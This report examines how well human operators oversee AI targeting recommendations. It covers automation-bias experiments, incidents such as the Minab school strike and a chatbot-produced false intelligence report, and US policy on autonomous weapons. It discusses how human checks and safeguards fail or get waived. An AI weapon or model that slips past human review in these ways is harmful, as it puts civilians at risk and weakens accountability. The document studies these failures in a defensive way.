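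One figure in the study is probably misleading. Both groups supposedly rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of all trials. Only about half the trials contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The figure seems to include everyone who kept their answer, even those who were already right. Rejecting good advice can still be deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS Vincennes had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew shot it down.

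The civilians came from a larger experiment with 9,000 adults. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) used it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* to study how people's knowledge of AI affects their reliance on it. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, and their familiarity and experience with it, into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20% chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25% for those in the middle and fell to 16% for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn explain this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand.

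If the researchers are right, a one-day introduction to AI could make an operator more likely to defer to it. But they compared people who already differed on the index, rather than giving anyone a course, and few people were near the top. Only 25 respondents answered both questions about AI correctly. The result also covers every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so people in the middle of the index may have relied on the AI more without making more mistakes.

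### Whether to kill

Unlike the cadets, who could check the AI's advice against the picture, participants in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) had to rely on memory. The participants played drone operators and were first reminded that mistakes could kill children. They saw eight images in succession, each for 0.65 seconds, with a symbol marking it as "enemy" or "ally". One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall the symbol and say how confident they were. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

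The robot's opinion was random. It told participants that it could make mistakes, but nobody told them whether they or the robot had been right.

In the first study, the 135 participants reversed 58% of the identifications that the robot disputed. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72%, the average for first answers, to 54%. The robot disagreed at random, so it was right only when the participant had been wrong, about 28% of the time. In the second study, the 423 online participants reversed 67% of the disputed identifications, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

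The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second study, people gave way in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of disagreements with a machine that displayed its verdict in a text box. They were somewhat less willing to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they took the idea of killing civilians seriously.

The participants had good reason to doubt their memory, and those who changed their answers had been much less confident in them than those who did not. They also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It is reasonable to defer to a system that performs better, but they were wrong to believe that the robot did. The results therefore don't prove that people will kill whenever a machine tells them to. They are most relevant to weapons whose error rate the operator doesn't know. An operator who is unsure what is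 in the picture offers little protection against such a weapon, even with the final say and a clear warning that it is fallible.

When the robot happened to agree, participants who kept their answer also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. An officer's statement that he was sure of a target is therefore weak evidence if the software had just agreed with him.

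### Advice about values

A wrong label gives an operator a false belief about the target, but Hälterlein and Weber worry that software could also change what the operator considers acceptable. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues came closer to testing this in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025). For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then had to choose who would die in an imaginary war. The options ranged from letting all 6 million soldiers die and saving all 4 million civilians to the reverse, with three compromises in between.

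After the cadets made a first choice, their assistant advised them to minimise total deaths. Almost half changed their minds, with no detectable difference between those advised by a robot (20 of 41) and those advised by a human (10 of 21). The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their minds the first time, 28 did so again, and 16 of them returned to their first choice. About a third of the cadets made a final choice that protected civilians more than their first, and only one made a final choice that protected civilians less.

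Tossell and colleagues had no comparison group without an adviser, so some cadets may have changed their answers because the researchers kept asking. Very few cadets wrote that they were just following the assistant. Most gave moral reasons, such as the number of lives saved or a soldier's duty to accept risk. This kind of influence is not necessarily a loss of control, since commanders have always listened to staff officers and lawyers. Unlike a human adviser, however, the same assistant could be installed in every headquarters, where it would push hundreds of commanders in the same direction at once.

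Working with AI may also change how responsible people feel. In *Influence of AI Behavior on Human Moral decisions, Agency, and Responsibility*, military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack by weighing the presence of enemies against the risk to others. According to the published version (2025), the cadets reported less responsibility when they worked with either of two AI systems. But an indirect measure of their sense of agency rose in the morally difficult cases. These results complicate tracing, which requires a person who understands their own responsibility, and they suggest that a questionnaire may not be enough to show whether an operator does.

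### Explanations that people don't read

Designers often propose explanations as the remedy for automation bias. At TNO, the Dutch institute behind several of the methods for human control, van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, tried out several kinds in a simulated hospital. Seven health professionals had to send patients to intensive care, to an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first worked alone and then with three designs:

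- The software advised, and the human made every decision.
- The software kept the routine patients and passed the morally difficult ones to the human, who could change this division.
- The software made every decision, using values that the human had given in a questionnaire, and the human could only watch.

The seven professionals generally felt in control with the first design. With the second, five found it hard to keep an overview because the software could fill a bed they needed for somebody else. With the third, they did not feel in control, although the software was applying their own stated values, and four said they felt little motivation to supervise the result. This is a problem for prior control because, even if rules set in advance work well, people who feel no responsibility for the result have less reason to supervise it.

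Participants liked the explanations afterwards but hardly used them at the time. One complained, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients". When the software's advice differed from their own view, many took this as a sign to change their decision. One reasoned that "all those other doctors probably know best", but the researchers had compiled the advice from the answers of ten non-experts.

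Van der Waa and colleagues tested very few people, had them all try the designs in the same order, and studied their experiences without comparing how well they treated patients with each design. The study is therefore better evidence about why people don't read explanations than about which design is best.

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured how explanations affect decisions. For each of 200 missions, 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. For half the missions, students saw a brief explanation of how heavily the program had weighted speed, fuel use and the risk of discovery. For the other half, they also saw its calculations, including how it had allowed for conditions such as rain. After each mission, the students learned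 whether they and the program had been right.

| | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The full explanation made students about four percentage points more accurate overall and a second faster per decision. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from accepting right advice more often. Their trust also rose, but they caught practically no more of the program's mistakes, even though those mistakes were visible in the full explanation as a missing symbol or a wrong number.

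In targeting, an explanation that worked like this one would help an air force attack more of the enemy's air-defence trucks without sparing any more lorry drivers. E-AID's heatmap may protect the drivers even less, because a highlighted patch of an image is harder to check than a wrong number.

The students' results also suggest that the earlier calculation about 200 vehicles was optimistic in assuming that operators would catch four out of five wrong flags and never reject a real SA-22. If operators did only as well as the students who had the full explanation, an operator reviewing the permissive threshold's 19 flags would approve attacks on an average of 8.6 SA-22s and 2.6 other vehicles. The strict threshold with no review would lead to attacks on 8 SA-22s and 1.9 other vehicles. The tasks are too different for these figures to be predictions, but the figures show that human review could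 easily protect civilians less than a stricter threshold would.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Tatasciore and colleagues cite one by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people given more explanation rejected fewer wrong recommendations. In another, Gegoff and colleagues told participants in advance how reliable the program would be. More explanation helped people catch the program's mistakes when they expected low reliability, but not when they expected high reliability. Perhaps people look for mistakes in an explanation only if they already have a reason to be suspicious.

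### Showing the machine's confidence

A confidence display might supply that reason. Half of Tatasciore's students also saw each recommendation marked "highly confident" or "somewhat confident", and knew that these labels meant 90% and 60%. On average, the display brought no improvement. It made students more suspicious of advice marked "somewhat confident" and less suspicious of advice marked "highly confident". They rejected 74% of the wrong recommendations with the first label, but only 64% of those with the second.

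The students were right to trust the second group more, since far fewer of its recommendations were wrong, but the remaining mistakes were harder to catch. An enemy who builds a good decoy is trying to cause this kind of mistake, in which the software gives a wrong recommendation with high confidence.

In an older experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, a confidence display did help pilots decide what to do about ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence showed less automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them simply rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right. Such a display is cheap and quick to read, but the two results together give no reason to rely on it as the main safeguard.

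### Deciding first, pausing and doing less

A designer could also hide the advice until the operator has made a judgement. This might help, because people can't copy an answer they haven't seen. The aircraft experiments, the robot experiments and the moral dilemma all worked this way, and they show that it is not enough. In Holbrook and colleagues' studies, participants changed most of the disputed identifications even though they had already committed themselves to an answer. None of these experiments can show how much hiding the advice helps, because none had a comparison group that saw the advice first.

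The operator's first judgement may not be independent either. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people classified images with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after the researchers removed it. An operator who has spent months with a flawed recogniser might therefore make its mistakes before seeing its label, or after an enemy cuts the data link to it.

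Deciding first also takes time. If the operator had to look through every vehicle in the valley before seeing any advice, the software would save no time. As a compromise, it could point out the 19 vehicles worth examining but withhold its labels until the operator had identified each one. The operator would know that the software had flagged each vehicle as suspicious, but would at least have to find out why.

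A related measure is to make users pause. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced people's overtrust in an AI with "cognitive forcing functions", features that make a user think before accepting advice. For example, the user may have to deliberate for a period before the advice appears, or press a button to see it. The task was planning healthy meals, which is very different from choosing targets. But these features address the problem in the TNO hospital, where help was available and people felt too rushed to use it. They slow users down on purpose, so they suit a headquarters much better than a cockpit.

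Limits on workload have indirect support. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and the TNO professionals said time pressure kept them from reading explanations. These results suggest that an operator with 20 recommendations an hour would catch more mistakes than one with 200. They do not show where the limit should be, because none of the three studies compared people who had a limit with people who did not. A limit would add no time to each decision if operators worked at the same pace, but it would reduce the number of targets an army could approve in a day.

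*Who is controlling whom?* suggests a more radical change, in which the human acts and the AI checks the human. This resembles the best use of Arkin's governor, which is to veto attacks that people have already approved. It also keeps the moral decision with a person and avoids making that person a "moral scapegoat" for the machine's errors. But the human still has to find the target, and the original problem returns if another program suggested it.

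### When the software is better than its user

Human checking becomes harder to justify as software improves. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* discusses five experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people compared faces with the help of a simulated recognition system. With a system that was more than 90% accurate, people did better than they had alone. But they still did worse than the system would have alone, because they overturned some of its right answers and accepted many of its wrong ones.

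Total accuracy gives equal weight to sparing an air-defence truck and killing a lorry driver, so it is not enough reason to remove the humans. Suppose a program recommends 100 attacks, 75 of them right, and officers perform like the students who had the full explanation. They would stop 18 of the 25 wrong attacks and about 7 of the 75 right ones, a trade-off few people would object to.

If 99 of the 100 recommendations were right and the officers' rates stayed the same, the officers would stop about nine right attacks and, on average, 0.7 wrong ones, or 12 right attacks for every wrong one. The check would lower the system's total accuracy from 99% to about 91%, so a commander who looked only at accuracy would want to abolish it. It could still be worth having, because most of the nine trucks might be available for attack later, while killing a driver by mistake can't be undone.

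In practice, the officers' rates would probably change. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which concluded that people make more automation bias errors with an aid that is constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Users of better software are therefore likely to miss a larger share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer of them.

### From the simulator to combat

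The advice in the aircraft and robot experiments was wrong about half the time, so participants had plenty of practice at disagreeing with it. An officer whose software has been right for weeks has had almost none, which is one reason to expect worse results in war than in the laboratory. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied a more realistic case, an aid's first failure after a run of good performance. Armies could test for this in exercises by inserting a rare mistake without warning.

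In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, participants looked for undersea threats with a program that pointed out possible targets. The program did not improve their performance while they were alert. As they tired, their detection with it did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms. This matters for any procedure in which an operator's certainty determines whether a target gets a second look.

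Soldiers may also do better than these experiments suggest. They have more training than students, and the cadets made fewer errors than civilians. An analyst in a headquarters may have other intelligence, colleagues to ask and several hours to decide. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. Their figures of 58% and 67% are therefore poor estimates of how often a targeting officer would defer, but the tendency to defer when unsure appears in too many different tasks to be peculiar to one game.

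Someone who knows that a mistake will kill a family may examine the image more carefully, or may be glad to let the machine share the decision. Experiments on cadets in their early twenties who have never ordered a strike can't show how real stakes affect operators, and no ethical experiment could reproduce those stakes. Researchers could still get much closer to real conditions by testing experienced targeting officers with their own software, at their normal pace and at the end of a long shift.

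Experiments would also need to include the rest of the organisation. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets individually, with no commander asking for more targets. They acknowledge that an army could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. The errors would then come from the procedure, and even an officer with no automation bias would approve the wrong target by following it.

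## Human checks on automated targeting in war

In laboratory tests, operators catch some of a machine's mistakes and miss many. In war, they also work for commanders who want results, use databases that other people maintain, and sometimes believe they are about to be killed. Outsiders know little about how well operators catch mistakes in these conditions, because armies seldom publish how many recommendations their officers reject. Most known cases became public because something had gone badly wrong.

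### Two Patriot shootdowns

During the Iraq War, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and an American F/A-18 on 2 April.

A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado. Their software had used its flight path to classify it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew had to check this label against the aircraft's identification signal and what they knew about the airspace, and they had about a minute to do so, according to the British military inquiry. They received no identification signal and knew little about the airspace because the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived. They fired in what they took to be self-defence and killed both airmen.

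Automation bias may have contributed, but even a sceptical crew would have had only a minute and almost nothing to check the label against. The inquiry also criticised the software's criteria, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

The second shootdown went differently, as Paul Scharre, one of URSA's advisers, recounts in his book *Army of None* (2018). The software reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to "ready", apparently to save time in case the threat turned out to be real. He thought he was only preparing for a decision to fire, but the battery was in auto-fire mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, and the F/A-18's pilot died.

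*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the shootdowns of the F/A-18 and the Tornado as disasters of excessive autonomy. That description fits the F/A-18 better, because people chose to attack the Tornado.

Narrower criteria or a working radio link might well have saved the Tornado. For the F/A-18, a rule to keep auto-fire off except during heavy missile attacks would probably have been enough. Such a rule would have had little downside in Iraq, where the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missile attacks at about 4,000 to one. With so many friendly aircraft in the sky, even a very low rate of false alarms will eventually kill someone. Most of the "air-defence vehicles" on the screen in the valley were civilian trucks for the same reason.

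Training was one of the army's remedies. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) reports that Patriot operators now practise such scenarios so that they do not trust the automation without good reason. This is sensible, but the laboratory evidence suggests that training will not remove automation bias, and it could not have given the first crew a view of the airspace.

### Lavender in Gaza

According to a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, an Israeli system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Officers then decided whether to approve each person as a target, taking as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They did not examine how the software had reached its conclusion. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites such approvals as an example of a human who is present but not in control. Keating's *Human oversight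 won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026) summarises the investigation as showing that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong up to 10% of the time.

The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, that Lavender is just a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

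The two accounts conflict mainly over whether analysts had already examined each person carefully before the final approval. If they hadn't, a 20-second check was close to worthless. At the reported error rate, a list of 1,000 people would contain up to 100 who were not militants, and at 20 seconds each, an officer could approve the whole list in less than six hours. Confirming that each target was a man would remove any women the software had included by mistake, but it would not protect a man who had bought a militant's old phone.

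The evidence for the short approvals comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, so it is weaker than the evidence on the Patriots. The army is much better placed to settle the matter, because it could publish, without naming anyone, how long officers spent on each person, how many they rejected and what they had to examine first.

If +972's account is right, changing the rules for using the system would have mattered most. Even with a screen showing all the evidence behind each rating, the officers would have needed an order to read it and enough time to do so. More time alone would not have helped officers who only checked the target's sex.

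Design could still make the problem better or worse. The Military Times opinion article *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) argues that a human whose only job is to approve a machine's actions is a design failure. Its example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from 1982. It stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue, sometimes hundreds of times a day. Six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal. Approving targets could become a similar habit, especially if officers never find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

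### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces prepared their strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines more than 150 data inputs. Maven, which contained Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours and 13,000 after a month.

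Staff officers used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Maven cut much of this work to several minutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies largely on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon investigation. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

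On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a military site. Between them, the Los Angeles Times, The Decoder and Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) describe seven chances to catch the mistake:

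| Chance to catch it | What happened |
|---|---|
| Satellite images from about 2017 | They showed new walls and entrances separating the school from the base, and by 2018 a football pitch |
| An analyst's note in 2019 | The analyst recorded the changes in a tool with no connection to the targeting database |
| Repeated reviews of the building | Nobody updated the database |
| Vetting of the underlying intelligence | This step is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone took it |
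| Human review in the last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers could have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images; it is unclear whether they did |
| Review by civilian-harm specialists | Planners did not involve them, and cuts had reduced Central Command's team from ten people to one |
| Maven | Some staff expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence |

The wrong classification was years old when Maven received it. Albergotti's sources blame the people who compiled the target lists, and he thinks AI could have prevented the strike by examining the images more closely or even searching the internet. The officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times six months later blamed overreliance on AI as well as old intelligence, rushed planning and the staff cuts. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for identifying flaws in the intelligence and that there is no evidence its software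 was at fault.

These accounts are more compatible than the headlines suggest. If all are accurate, some staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound. But The New Indian Express stresses that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that in late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry and AI's role was unresolved.

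David Petraeus, the retired general in that headline, is probably right about the final call, but that is not very reassuring. Anyone who relied on the database at the last step would have seen the same wrong classification as everyone before them. United Nations investigators judged that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which the principle of precaution requires, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". They found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

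A different design could have mattered here. Maven could have shown the date of the newest image anyone had examined, or kept a building off the strike list until somebody had compared it with a recent image. Either requirement can be tested without a theory of moral reasoning. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has also tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. These changes may well prevent another Minab, but they also give staff more reason to assume that the software will warn them, and the next mistake might be one that the new function was not built to find.

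A different rule of use, requiring civilian-harm specialists to review every target, might also have saved the children. Such reviews had become routine but were never mandatory. If each review took half an hour, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which ten people could do in a little over a week. The one person left at Central Command would need more than twelve weeks. The rule would therefore have forced the Pentagon to keep the staff, postpone some strikes or reduce the number of targets. Even then, it is unclear whether the specialists would have noticed the school.

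The rush also had a different cause from the Patriot crew's. A Patriot crew has only a minute when a missile is incoming. In Iran, no Iranian missile was in the air when the administration demanded an overwhelming assault and so shortened the time for finalising targets. A delay might have lost some of the military value of surprise, but nobody had to put the school on the first day's list, since the building had stood there for years and would still have been there a week later.

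The speed was probably not worth it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

### The Chinese ship

Human checking did stop a serious mistake later in the same war. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that the US military had acted on a report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, which relays details from their CNN story, an analyst at a special operations headquarters in Hawaii had asked a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals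 intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

Officials called off the operation after they took a closer look at the report and learned that AI had helped to produce it. By then, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. One source said the report "almost started a war".

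The officials had only one ship to consider, not a thousand targets, and boarding a Chinese vessel is serious enough to make people reread the report. But they looked more closely only at a very late stage, and nothing in the story suggests that a procedure required them to.

A design change or a rule could have caught the error days or weeks sooner. The report could have carried a label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with the manifest attached. Or a rule could have required a second analyst to read the manifest before anyone circulated the report. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to explain where their data came from, but that AI makes it much easier to be confident while seeing less of the data. The standard format probably added to that confidence here by making a chatbot's guess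 look like an analyst's finding.

The whole account depends on unnamed sources, and CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst used.

### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In the other cases, a human had at least a formal chance to stop the attack. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Operators had directed the drone towards the station. Onboard software chose what to hit in the last stretch of the flight, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which summarises a New York Times investigation.

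The software had learned to recognise objects such as propane tanks and had selected a target, but the drone never reached it. The drone failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and blew up, killing people sheltering below. They died because the drone could not fly around the building, not because the software had targeted them.

The physical evidence is unusually detailed. The drone had no antenna for remote control, and air-defence officials said that none of the roughly six drones in the group emitted radio traffic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* explains that the drone's small Nvidia computer was not encrypted, so investigators could read the terrain images it used for navigation and the code listing the kinds of object it would attack. Nvidia confirmed the make of the computer from photographs. The investigators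 worked for Ukraine, which has an interest in the result, but a strike drone with no antenna and a list of target classes would be difficult to explain in any other way.

Tom's Hardware calls this "fully autonomous targeting", which slightly overstates the software's role. People had already picked the petrol station, and the software chose only where on the site to strike. In that respect the drone is more like a guided torpedo than a munition that searches a whole valley for targets, although nobody could call it back if a bus pulled in.

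A pilot watching through a camera might have prevented the deaths if they had seen the apartment building in time. But attackers value drones without a radio link because the enemy has no link to jam, so a rule requiring one would remove much of the reason to use these weapons. Better navigation might also have saved these three people by letting the drone reach the propane tanks, but that could easily have killed others.

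Software that blocked attacks on petrol stations in cities would have helped if the attackers had wanted to use it, but they had chosen the station themselves and loaded a list of objects that included propane tanks. No method for building human values into a weapon protects civilians from people who intend to attack the place where they are. The old rule that attackers may aim only at military objectives is the useful one here, and it would have applied equally to a drone with a pilot.

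People in Zaporizhzhia have started putting plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the weapons' image recognition. This may work, but software that can't find its usual target could pick a worse one. Both Russia and Ukraine have used such weapons. Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware.

### What the cases imply for ethics by design

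Nobody has shown that any of these systems went through ethics by design from start to finish, so their failures do not refute the method. A supporter could reasonably say that a good team would have made the Patriot's "ready" setting clearer or made Maven display the age of its images.

But such a team would have had to examine much more than the screen. In Minab, the most useful improvement might have been to connect two databases that predate Maven, and no change to the Patriot's display could have replaced its missing communications equipment. Stakeholder workshops tend to concentrate on the new product. A developer who wants to protect civilians would do better to start with a wrongly classified building and trace the error through every office and program until somebody catches it.

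A September 2026 analysis of eight cases from 1988 to 2025 found that no single safeguard is enough, partly because a measure against one kind of error can encourage another. The crew of the USS Vincennes would have spared the Iranian airliner if they had trusted their system more, while some of the staff preparing the Minab strike at Central Command's headquarters in Florida trusted theirs too much. Telling operators to be sceptical of the machine would have been good advice for the Florida staff but bad advice for the Vincennes crew, and both groups needed a way to check whether the machine was right.

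Researchers can't tell from these cases how often human checks fail. If an officer at Central Command had rejected a second school as a target on the same day, the public would probably never have heard of it. To estimate a failure rate, researchers would need to know how many wrong recommendations officers stopped and how many they let through. A month with 13,000 strikes should have produced plenty of records of both.

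## Whether design constraints bind governments and suppliers

Much of what ethics by design produces is as easy to undo as a military command's internal procedures. US Central Command tightened its own targeting procedures after the Minab strike, but it could loosen them at any time unless its superiors, the president or Congress required it to keep them.

Suppose the air force has bought a loitering munition for use in the valley, and the munition has two safeguards. It may search for at most 30 minutes, and it must send an operator a picture and wait for approval before it attacks. Two years later the enemy starts jamming the data link, and a commander wants the munition to search for six hours and attack without approval. With the error rate from the earlier example (1% of civilian trucks mislabelled, 200 trucks passing in six hours), the longer search alone would raise the chance of at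 least one false match from about 16% to 87%. The engineers could make both changes in an afternoon. Whether they do depends on whose permission the air force needs, whether new software triggers a new review, and what happens to anyone who skips that review.

### The Pentagon's ethical principles

In the United States, the safeguards would rest partly on five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. ASIMOV's contractors are trying to turn these same principles into benchmarks. The principle closest to a design requirement is "governable", meaning that people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. A 2021 memo added six tenets for putting the principles into practice, including real-time monitoring.

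In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). But four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment.

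Some of these projects were at an early stage and may still comply. This only partly excuses them, because ethics by design is supposed to influence requirements early.

Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. By February, the division that helps teach staff about them had filled three of its ten posts, leaving one person for every hundred projects, and the GAO thought the Pentagon unlikely to fill the rest.

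### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is firmer. It applies to the whole Department of Defense and incorporates the 2020 principles. The current public text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), directs officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing those principles, which is roughly what ethics by design calls for.

Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the munition before formal development, and a slightly different group of three would have to approve it again before the air force fielded it. They would check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that it accounts for risks to things it is not meant to hit. They would also check that it finishes its attacks within the time and area the commander intends or, if it cannot, stops or asks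 an operator for more input.

The directive does not rule out a six-hour search. If the commander intends the search to last six hours, a munition that stops after six hours complies. Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office when the directive came out, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

Many systems do not need review by the three officials. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. It also exempts "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected, such as a particular column of trucks. A program like Maven, which finds possible targets and ranks them for an operator, probably avoids the review too, because it is semi-autonomous at most and the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. *Defining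 Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes to fix this by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

A software update reopens the review if the new algorithms, targets or surroundings differ substantially from the approved ones and so fall outside the approval. Removing the munition's requirement for operator approval would surely count. It is harder to say when a series of small changes would. If the supplier retrained the recogniser every month, each version might differ little from the last, but the one in use after two years could behave quite differently from the one officials approved. The directive also requires later changes to be tested to make sure that critical safety features still work. But the office that directs much of this testing faced a proposed budget cut of two thirds in 2026, according to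 *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

In "cases of urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if one of four senior officials asks. The directive does not limit how long the waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. The general duties still apply, so the munition would still need testing, a legal review and a design that allows human judgment. But perhaps nobody outside the air force would check how well it had carried out those duties.

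The directive names no penalty for breaking it. Superiors can discipline their subordinates, but the public would probably not find out why. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through the process. They were little more forthcoming when DefenseScoop published *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The senior review may be rigorous, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever rejected a weapon.

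### New orders in 2026

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers of AI models to accept "any lawful use" of them. A supplier could still point out that a use is illegal, but could no longer reserve the right to object to a legal one. The law leaves a lot open. For example, no treaty limits a munition's search to 30 minutes, so a supplier that wanted this limit in its contract would be asking for more than the law requires.

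The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April forecasts AI that initiates actions, but it also urges restraint. According to NDTV, it contains new material on reducing civilian harm, warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" for decisions made with AI. It does not supply those guidelines, and American joint doctrine traditionally lets commanders depart from it in exceptional circumstances. The Pentagon approved the revision without announcing it, and the newest public version dates from 2018, so an outsider would struggle to show that a commander had ignored the revised doctrine.

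On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. Engineers could derive decent requirements from these definitions. Trump accuses America's rivals of having little regard for human oversight, but the memorandum sets no minimum for it.

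The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued for tighter definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new directive appears to have become public by early December, so it is impossible to say what one would change. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued new rules without publishing them, as it did with the targeting doctrine. The memorandum provides for a classified annex.

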